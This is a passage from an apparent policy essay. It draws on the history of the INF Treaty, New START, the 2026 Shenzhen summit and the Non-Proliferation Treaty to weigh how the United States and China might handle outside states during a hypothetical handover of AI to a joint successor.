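The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In Paris that October he offered to negotiate directly with France and Britain about their forces, and both declined. On 15 January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage would remove Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. He dropped the demand for a Soviet force to match the British and French ones, and asked instead that Britain and France not build up their nuclear arms and that the United States not transfer missiles to other countries. The other nuclear powers would join in the second stage.

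The British and French governments would not accept even this smaller demand, because a freeze would have stopped their new missile programmes. Britain had ordered Trident missiles, which could carry many more warheads than Polaris, and France was fitting its submarines with missiles that carried six warheads instead of one.

Gorbachev dropped the demand concerning British and French missiles at his meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Under the resulting terms, each side could keep missiles carrying 100 warheads, none of them in Europe (*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). The meeting then failed because Gorbachev insisted on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. The concession therefore had no practical effect until 28 February 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. The National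 Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls this separation "untying the package".

| Date | Proposal | Soviet missiles in Europe | New American missiles in Europe | British and French missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan's zero option | None | None | Not counted |
| July 1982 | Nitze and Kvitsinsky's package | 75 SS-20s | 75 cruise missile launchers | Not counted |
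| December 1982 | Andropov's first offer | About 162 | None | Matched one for one |
| October 1983 | Andropov's revised offer | About 140 SS-20s | None | Matched by warheads |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev's abolition plan | None | None | No build-up |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik terms | None | None | Not counted |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | None | None | Not counted |

### Why Gorbachev gave way

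One explanation is that Moscow wanted to get rid of the Pershing II more than it wanted compensation for the allied missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet leaders thought it could destroy their command centres with almost no warning. American specialists argued that it lacked the range and accuracy to do so, but Moscow did not believe them. By autumn 1986 all 108 were in place, so Moscow could no longer hope to keep them out without making concessions.

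The Soviet military had its own reason to remove nuclear weapons from Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the January 1986 plan to the General Staff, whose studies had shown that troops could not advance quickly across a radioactive battlefield. If both sides withdrew their nuclear missiles, the Soviet advantage in tanks and soldiers would matter more, even with British and French missiles still in place.

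Others emphasise Gorbachev himself, who believed the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev was willing to take the risk because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. If so, he had little reason to match British and French missiles. He may also have hoped to win over West European opinion and divide NATO, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev’s European Gamble* suggested when he signed the treaty.

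The order of events partly supports the first explanation. Moscow pressed the claim hardest when doing so might have stopped the American deployment, and dropped it once the missiles had arrived. But a bargain over the Pershing II does not explain why Gorbachev separated the treaty from missile defence, or why he destroyed twice as many missiles as Reagan and included the new SS-23, which his generals wanted to keep. Gorbachev's belief that a Western attack was unlikely explains those decisions better. The General Staff's archives are still closed, so historians cannot say how much weight it gave to the British and French forces.

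In all these explanations, Gorbachev received something for dropping the claim, because American missiles left Europe. A handover would differ on this point, and Chinese leaders would need a similarly valuable concession from Washington to overlook AI systems in allied countries.

### West Germany's 72 missiles

In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed removing shorter-range missiles as well, which became known as the "double zero". This raised the question of the Pershing 1a, which had a range of more than 700 km. West Germany owned 72 of these missiles, but American troops guarded their nuclear warheads, and only the US president could release the warheads for use.

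Moscow wanted the treaty to require West Germany to scrap its Pershing 1a missiles. Washington refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons and wanted the agreement to stay bilateral. When Chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted the double zero in June, he told parliament that the Pershing 1a was not part of the deal. *Milestones*, a State Department history, says NATO's approval of the plan that summer removed the last major obstacle, but the German missiles were still in dispute. According to Zadra's *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations* (1989), the Soviet Union offered on 23 July to give up both ranges of missile worldwide if the deal included the Pershing 1a. The offer covered the 100 warheads that the Reykjavik terms had allowed the Soviet Union in Asia.

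Kohl settled the matter on 26 August by promising that West Germany would dismantle the missiles and not replace them, provided that the two powers resolved their differences over inspections, ratified the treaty and kept to its timetable for destroying their own missiles. The United States agreed a week later to withdraw the warheads. Richter notes that the negotiators scheduled the withdrawal for the last 15 days of the three-year period, after the two powers had destroyed all their own missiles. The treaty's protocol on destroying missiles referred only to warheads released by unilateral decision from "existing programs of cooperation" and did not mention West Germany.

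Kohl was under pressure from Washington, which wanted the treaty, and from the Liberals in his coalition, who wanted the double zero. His party had also done badly in two state elections in May. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that public opinion and his own government influenced Kohl more than foreign pressure did. West Germany's missiles were also old, and he could not have kept them useful without American help.

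Soviet allies had similar missiles. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, which Moscow had handed over before the treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. American officials complained that Moscow had concealed these missiles during the negotiations. The East European governments eventually chose to destroy them, and Richter says that treaty inspectors did not verify the destruction.

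Kohl's promise is a useful model for outsiders to an AI handover. A third state could pledge to shut down its most advanced AI programme once the two powers had finished their swap. It would not have to sign their agreement or disarm before them. Unlike the Soviet unilateral statement on submarines in 1972, such a pledge would limit only the state that made it.

How well the INF precedent applies depends on how much an outsider needs one of the parties. The German missiles would have lost their nuclear role at once without American warheads, but the United Arab Emirates could keep training models on the chips it already owned. A foreign government that used an American model on American-controlled servers would be closer to the German case, since Washington could withdraw access, but a government with its own copy of a model could ignore Washington. The SS-23 case also suggests that a party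 might transfer model weights to an ally shortly before signing.

### Inspections in countries that hosted missiles

Many of the missiles covered by the treaty were in countries that had not signed it. The treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* calls these "basing countries". The United States had nine missile bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and the Soviet Union had missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Each side wanted to inspect the other's bases abroad, so the host governments had to let foreign inspectors in.

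Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain signed an agreement with the United States in Brussels on 11 December 1987, three days after the INF Treaty was signed. The agreement, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1997), allowed Soviet inspections at American sites and required the host countries to help. Under Article I, the hosts took on only the treaty obligations they had expressly accepted, and the United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its own facilities. Belgium also exchanged notes directly with Moscow in February 1988 (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 1988).

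Moscow gave at least 16 hours' notice of an inspection, and the United States passed the details to the host country, which then had 90 minutes to approve the flight. Inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named the site they wanted to see. The host had to help them reach it within nine hours, but could examine their equipment, send its own escorts and object to any inspector with a criminal record. The limit on these short-notice visits was 20 a year at first and fell to 10 a year for the last five years of a 13-year term. The United States also promised that it would not accept changes to the inspection rules affecting the hosts unless they consented.

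On the NATO side, the INF Treaty covered only American missiles. Soviet inspectors visited Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, to check that the American cruise missiles there had gone, but they had no right to visit the Scottish base of Britain's Polaris submarines. An AI handover between the United States and China could copy this arrangement, letting Chinese inspectors into an American-owned data centre in France but not into one owned by Mistral, a French AI company. American companies own a good deal of the AI hardware outside the United States, so similar agreements could cover much of it.

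Inspecting a data centre would be harder than inspecting a missile base. The American military controlled its bases, but private companies own data centres and rent them to many customers, who would object to foreign inspectors seeing their work. Soviet inspectors often only had to measure a container from outside. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, but a chip looks the same whichever model it is running. They would need access to the software or tamper-evident hardware of the kind described in *AI 2027*.

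Countries that host data centres might also be less willing to admit inspectors than the five European hosts were in 1987. Those inspectors were confirming the removal of missiles that many of the hosts' citizens had opposed. The UAE has invested heavily in data centres and would lose if they were converted. It could reasonably demand a share of the joint successor's services, or at least the kind of veto over rule changes that the European hosts obtained.

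The two powers would have to arrange this in advance. The INF host agreement entered into force on the same day as the treaty, in June 1988, almost six months after it was signed. That delay mattered little because destroying the missiles took three years, but a similar delay could take up most of an AI swap that lasted only a few months.

### What made the British and French missiles tolerable

Moscow could accept a ban that exempted America's allies because the ban covered only one class of weapon. The INF Treaty removed less than 5% of the two powers' nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept about 10,000 strategic warheads and could aim some of them at London and Paris.

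A handover would leave neither power with a national reserve like this. The two powers could imitate the INF Treaty more closely by giving up only one category of AI, such as systems for cyberattack, and keeping the rest. That would be a much smaller agreement and hard to enforce, because a general-purpose model can often be adapted to a banned use.

The British and French forces were also slow to change. France's stockpile roughly doubled between 1979 and 1991, and Britain's first Trident submarine went on patrol in 1994, fourteen years after Thatcher's government agreed to buy the missiles. Moscow could anticipate such programmes and respond. An AI company like Mistral can train a new model in months, and could reach the parties' level of capability within the three years that the superpowers took to destroy their INF missiles.

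The outsiders also acted in 1987. Barton recounts in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* that Thatcher had "mixed feelings" about the zero option, and Geiger describes how her government then pressed for a "firebreak" to stop further nuclear cuts in Europe. That November, France and West Germany agreed to form a joint brigade and a defence council, partly in response to the prospect of fewer American missiles. They did so within an alliance that Washington led. Middle powers that distrusted a US-Chinese successor could similarly pool chips and researchers, and some of them, such as India, have no alliance with either party that might restrain them.

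## China and the end of two-power nuclear limits, 2019 to 2026

China, like Britain and France, was not a party to the INF Treaty, and in 1987 neither superpower insisted on including it. Over the next three decades China built up the class of weapons that the United States and Russia had destroyed. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in April 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95% of which would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Most carried conventional warheads and could hit American bases and ships in East Asia.

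Russia complained about countries outside the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the United States did. In October 2007 Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty while its neighbours were not bound by it. Later that month Russia and the United States issued a joint statement at the United Nations inviting all other countries to give up the missiles the treaty banned. No country with a significant number of them accepted.

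### Why the INF Treaty ended

In July 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. The INF Treaty let each side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed stand on land. According to Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence in 2018, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed stand, then fired the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Either test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile of banned range.

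Russia said the missile could fly only 480 km, and in January 2019 it showed foreign officers the launcher and the missile's container, neither of which could prove the range. It also accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. Washington never published its flight data, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so outsiders could not settle the matter themselves. But Russia probably did violate the treaty. NATO's foreign ministers, whose governments had seen American intelligence, jointly declared it in violation in December 2018.

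Washington also had a motive for leaving the treaty that concerned China. John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued in 2011 that the United States should widen the treaty to countries such as China or leave it. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw, he complained about both Russia and China. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The next day the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and on 18 August the US military tested a land-based cruise missile.

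Russia's violation did not force the United States to leave. The Obama administration had stayed in the treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it, and American missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed, could already reach the same Russian targets. The violation did give Washington legal grounds to leave and the support of European allies, who would hardly have backed leaving a treaty that Russia obeyed. China's missiles help to explain why the Trump administration did so little to save the treaty. The US Army's first overseas deployment of its new Typhon launcher, which can fire missiles of the formerly banned range, was to the Philippines in April 2024.

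A wider treaty was never likely, because China would have had to scrap most of its missile force while the United States kept its missiles at sea and in the air. In February 2019 Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, publicly asked China to join, and the senior Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi refused.

### New START and its lapse

Only one treaty then limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* lists the other limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 including those not deployed. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The treaty did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

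The first Trump administration wanted China included in any successor to New START. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph, though China had not agreed to come. President Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, the longest extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation two years later, after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

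New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States justified letting it lapse by calling it obsolete because it left out China, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Russian officials said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, but neither country has inspectors in place to check. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers.

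### The five arsenals in 2026

The table shows each country's estimated military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Most of the figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, as reproduced in Adda247's *US vs Russia vs Asia*. China's comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported by DW.

| Country | Warheads | Share of Russia's stockpile | Expected change |
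|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 100% | Uncertain since New START expired |
| United States | 3,700 | 86% | Government has decided on an increase |
| China | 620 | 14% | More than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Pentagon |
| France | 290 | 7% | Government has decided on an increase |
| Britain | 225 | 5% | Government has decided on an increase |

China's arsenal has grown fastest. RTVE reports that it had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. But according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*, SIPRI thinks China could have as many intercontinental missiles as either country by the end of the decade. Chinese officials fear that American missile defences, combined with accurate non-nuclear missiles, could leave a small Chinese force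 unable to retaliate.

France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. France also plans a new airbase for nuclear-armed aircraft. In 2021, Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads, after earlier planning to cut to 180, and stopped publishing how many it keeps ready for use. Both governments have made it harder to count their weapons in a future treaty.

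### Three demands that do not fit together

Washington, Beijing and Moscow set different conditions for new limits. Trump wants a modernised agreement that includes China. China says that the countries with far larger arsenals must cut theirs first. Sputnik's Chinese service quoted Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokesperson, on 16 October 2026 as saying that China's forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. Beijing would prefer the five powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that critics consider such a promise unenforceable.

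Russia wants nuclear limits to count British and French weapons, as the Soviet Union did. Putin raised this when he suspended New START in 2023, arguing that NATO's nuclear powers formed a single force. Britain and France gave his view some support in July 2025, when they declared that they could coordinate their independent forces. Russia's numerical case is also stronger than the Soviet Union's was. British and French warheads equalled 2–4% of the Soviet total between 1972 and 1991 and now equal 12% of Russia's, although Britain and France together have far fewer warheads than in 1991. Like China, they refuse to join such limits on the grounds that their arsenals are small.

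Cuts large enough to satisfy China would give Russia a stronger reason to insist on counting British and French warheads. Trump told Fox News in November that Chinese officials had offered to stop their build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That would leave the United States with 1,700, still almost three times China's present number but only 39% of Russia's, so Washington would need a Russian cut as well. If Russia also went down to 1,700, it would face 2,215 American, British and French warheads, 1.3 times its own number, whereas today the three Western stockpiles together are slightly smaller than Russia's.

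Only Trump has described this Chinese offer. He was not keen on it and told Reuters after the summit that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half of them (Soha's *Ông Trump tiết lộ thỏa thuận đặc biệt với Trung Quốc*).

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first three-way summit of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). Three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

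The declaration sets no limit on any arsenal, provides for no inspections, and does not mention Britain or France. Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), notes that it also has no timetable and names no delegations. The three governments found it easier to agree that other countries should not acquire nuclear weapons than to agree on anything about their own. Xi suggested regular summits and a crisis channel, but La Nación's *Qué ganaron Trump, Putin y Xi con la cumbre* reports that the leaders formalised neither.

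Xi's opening statement left out China's usual condition that the larger arsenals must shrink first. The Arms Control Association noted the omission, which might mean that Beijing is becoming more flexible. But Xi also called for the complete destruction of all nuclear weapons, a decades-old Chinese position that requires no immediate action from China. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that he understood China's position to be unchanged. He told Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, and that any talks would have to cover new military technologies as well as nuclear weapons.

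Small steps look more feasible. The United States and Russia already warn each other before they launch long-range missiles, and so do China and Russia. A three-way agreement would extend these warnings to launches between the United States and China. China voluntarily gave notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026, which suggests that it sees some value in the practice. The European Council on Foreign Relations discusses a more ambitious step, a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three countries. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed this limit even if it filled every launcher it has, so China could easily accept it.

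### How the excluded states reacted

European leaders were meeting in Berlin that day to support Ukraine. "A Yalta format will not bring peace," the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told reporters, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. He was referring to the 1945 conference where the Soviet, American and British leaders helped to shape post-war Europe. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had said before the summit that nothing would come of it because the three leaders agreed on nothing (PRO TV Chișinău's *Întâlnirea istorică Trump-Xi-Putin, minimalizată de Franța*). Afterwards, President Emmanuel Macron said that the declaration did not reorganise the world, according to AFP's *Macron says Trump-Xi-Putin declaration not 'reorganization of the world'* (2026).

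The European Council on Foreign Relations' *After Putin’s photo op, Europe must rejoin great-power diplomacy* argues that the summit began to make it normal for three powers to discuss nuclear risk without the states it affects. It recommends that European governments prepare their own proposals and coordinate through the EU and NATO, because Moscow will try to deal with them one at a time. Taiwan's government had played down the meeting in advance, and its spokesperson on Chinese affairs expected the island to be a peripheral subject, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

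Britain and France complain about being excluded from talks that they would rather not join on Russia's terms. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that they could take part in the notification and crisis measures, which would demand little of them and might help to bring China in. Taking part would also make it harder for them to refuse when Moscow asked to count their warheads.

### Why equality among three is harder

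Equal ceilings let two countries match each other, but with three countries, each faces combined forces twice the size of its own. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the United States and Russia keep New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads while China gradually increases its deployed warheads to the same number.

| Chinese deployed warheads | Warheads facing the United States | American share of that number | Chinese warheads as a share of the 3,100 facing China |
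|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,550 | 100% | 0% |
| 600 | 2,150 | 72% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2,550 | 61% | 32% |
| 1,550 | 3,100 | 50% | 50% |

Two countries cannot each match the combined forces of the other and a third country unless the third has none. If the three forces are *a*, *b* and *c*, the first country needs *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and the second needs *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding the two conditions and cancelling gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so *c* must be zero. The United States and the Soviet Union could treat equality as a fair rule as long as China's force was small enough to ignore.

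An unequal agreement is possible in principle. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Under a similar ratio today, China would have to accept third place permanently, while an equal ceiling near present American levels would allow China to multiply its stockpile by six.

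How much this matters depends on what a government wants its weapons for. A government that only needs to be able to destroy an attacker's cities can ignore the size of the arsenals it faces, provided that enough of its own weapons would survive an attack. China kept a few hundred warheads for decades while facing many thousands. But American planners also target an enemy's missiles, and China has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts since 2020. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640, or 41% of the deployed warheads New START allowed the United States. Under that strategy, a limit that seemed sufficient against Russia alone no longer does, and American officials have used this argument to call for a larger force.

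Much also depends on whether Russia and China would act together. They have no treaty that obliges either to fight for the other, but they have grown closer since 2022, and the table's worst case looks less far-fetched to Washington than it did in 2010.

### Reserves against a rising third AI power

The United States already keeps a nuclear reserve that it could use to counter a third power. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that it has about 1,770 deployed warheads and another 1,930 stored as a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises. Russia also keeps a reserve. New START limited neither, and each side tolerated the other's because inspectors could check the deployed force and launchers take time to load. Now that the treaty has lapsed, loading stored warheads is the quickest way for either country to expand its deployed force.

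Washington and Beijing would have the same reason to hold back some national AI hardware during a handover. Suppose each keeps just enough to match the strongest outsider, a force of size *T*. China would then have *T* but face 2*T*, the American reserve plus the outsider. If China raised its reserve to 2*T*, the United States would face 3*T* and want more. As with warheads, each government would want to match the other and the outsider combined, so no pair of reserves could satisfy both. The increases would stop only if each were sure that the other would not side with the outsider, and Beijing could hardly be sure of that if the outsider were Japan or Britain.

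The joint successor could break this cycle if it defended both powers. Based on present shares of the world's AI computing power, the successor would run about 74% when the swap is 90% complete, the United States 7% and China 1%. An outsider with 2% and the remaining American hardware would together have about 9%.

The parties to a handover might have to deal with rising outsiders early. When the Trump administration set out Chinese flags at its 2020 arms talks with Russia, China had roughly 320 warheads, about 8% of the American stockpile. The same percentage of China's present AI computing power is less than 1% of the world's, and the projects announced in France and the United Arab Emirates would each exceed that share by 2031. Washington was reacting more to the growth it expected in China's arsenal than to the arsenal's size in 2020, and Chinese planners could judge a French or Emirati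 data centre in the same way.

AI capacity can also grow much faster than a nuclear arsenal. Suppose an outsider begins with 2% of the world's AI computing power and multiplies it by 2.5 each year, the chip industry's recent growth rate, while the two powers add nothing. It would pass China's present 10% after 21 months and America's 72% after almost four years. Neither would happen during a swap of several months, but both could if the two powers stopped buying chips afterwards and let everyone else continue.

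China makes its own warheads and missiles, so no foreign supplier could have stopped its nuclear build-up. Most non-party states and private developers, by contrast, would need imported chips to expand their AI capabilities that fast. If American and Chinese planners trusted export controls to prevent this, they could keep smaller reserves, but Beijing would be relying on Washington to enforce the controls against US allies.

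## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with outsiders

The two superpowers left British, French and Chinese weapons out of the limits they set on their own arsenals, but they asked nearly every other country to renounce nuclear weapons. They did so through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which American and Soviet diplomats drafted together and opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Five years earlier, Washington had hoped that Moscow would help it stop a single outsider, China, from getting the bomb, by force if necessary.

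### American approaches to Moscow about China's bomb

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. France, which was still developing its weapons, and China, which had not yet tested one, refused to join. Two days after the signing, China's ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*.

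He had some grounds for suspicion. That January, President John F. Kennedy had told his advisers that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to halt or delay China's bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace what followed. In April the American military chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, from diplomacy and sabotage to a blockade, air attacks and a small nuclear weapon. They thought it was unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, but said Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in. A Pentagon official then drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with American and Soviet aircraft bombing Chinese sites together.

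On 15 July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said he could not isolate China while France stayed out of the test ban, and that countries became more restrained once they had nuclear weapons. He would also have found it hard to justify plotting with Washington against a fellow communist state. Harriman thought Khrushchev preferred to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

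Moscow was more worried about West Germany than about China. The United States was planning a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, the Multilateral Force, which would have given West Germany a role in decisions about their use. When Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, Dobrynin complained about the fleet instead. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said the allies were too deeply involved. Beijing could likewise ask for limits on American allies before helping Washington to stop other countries' AI programmes.

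### The decision to let China test

In April 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, finished a secret study of an attack on China's nuclear sites. He thought one large benefit would be that India lost its most immediate reason to build a bomb. But American intelligence might have missed some sites, China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and an attack would delay China's program by only four or five years. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the risks.

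Henry Rowen of the Defense Department argued the opposite that September, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He thought a limited, non-nuclear air attack could destroy the two key installations. Even a delay of two to five years was valuable, he said, given how much Soviet power had grown in the 15 years since Moscow's first test. His colleagues worried about the precedent, since Egypt might feel free to bomb Israel's reactor. Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's planning staff, suggested that a strike would be easier to justify if Washington and Moscow had just concluded a major arms control agreement. A US-Chinese AI agreement could likewise make action against an outsider easier to justify.

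On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack without Soviet help. Ten days later Bundy told Dobrynin that Washington was ready to discuss the problem privately. Dobrynin indicated that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted, and gently reminded him that the Soviet Union still had a treaty with China. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

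American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and concentrated on a reactor at Baotou, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Washington thought was unfinished. An attack on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the bomb's uranium. Two AI powers planning to disable an outsider's project could make a similar mistake, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

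A treaty gave both governments a way to deal with the next country without attacking China. In late 1963, Rusk said that China accounted for 95% of the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). After China's nuclear test, a committee advising President Johnson rejected an attack and called for a treaty. By then Washington was most concerned about India and Japan.

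### The bargain of 1968

The superpowers presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967, after the United States had let the Multilateral Force lapse. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to make or acquire them.

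Members without the bomb get two things in return. Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and commits members that can share it to do so. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Several non-nuclear states refused to accept a permanent treaty, so its first term was 25 years from 1970. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

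The treaty relies on safeguards, which are checks that a country is not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Each non-nuclear member declares its material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors at first concentrated on declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA then wrote the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

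Article III also affects non-members by restricting their suppliers. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material. The treaty placed no duty on India, but it limited what Canada or West Germany could sell there.

A member that decides extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests can leave the treaty by giving three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. The Council can discuss the member's reasons, but the treaty gives it no power to reject them. Three months would be a large part of a swap like the one in *AI 2027*, so an AI agreement with the same clause would let a member leave halfway through.

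### Supplier controls after India's test

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. Canada froze its nuclear cooperation with India, and in 1975 seven exporting countries met in London to agree on common rules. France, which was not a member of the NPT, took part alongside the Soviet Union and the United States. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978.

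France could join the suppliers group without accepting the treaty because the group was an informal arrangement among governments. France only had to stop certain sales, and it cancelled plans to sell South Korea and Pakistan reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. A group of chip suppliers could likewise include governments that did not intend to join a US-Chinese handover. Including Taiwan, the most important supplier, would be harder because Beijing opposes its membership in official bodies.

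The superpowers also shared intelligence about outsiders. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow alerted Washington, American satellites confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. It called off the test but later secretly built six bombs.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to export nuclear reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner and whose companies hoped to sell reactors there. India kept its weapons and agreed to inspections only at the sites it classed as civil. Its case suggests that outsiders with something to offer can get better terms by waiting.

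### Who joined and who stayed out

The table shows the main outsiders. The warhead numbers are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for January 2025.

| Country | Position under the NPT | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| China | Joined in March 1992 | Tested in 1964 |
| France | Joined in August 1992 | Tested in 1960 |
| South Africa | Joined in July 1991 | Built six, then dismantled them before joining |
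| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998, about 180 warheads |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998, about 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | Has never confirmed having any, about 90 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | First tested in 2006, about 50 |

France and China stayed out for 22 years after the treaty entered into force in 1970. They kept all their weapons when they joined, because both met the treaty's 1967 cut-off for recognition as nuclear powers. The same cut-off made joining much harder for India, which would have to disarm first. An AI agreement with a similar cut-off would give lagging countries a reason to train a powerful model before that date.

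North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal and built nuclear weapons. It first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after IAEA inspectors found that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it resumed the withdrawal and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether it legally left, and the Security Council imposed sanctions only after its first nuclear test, in 2006.

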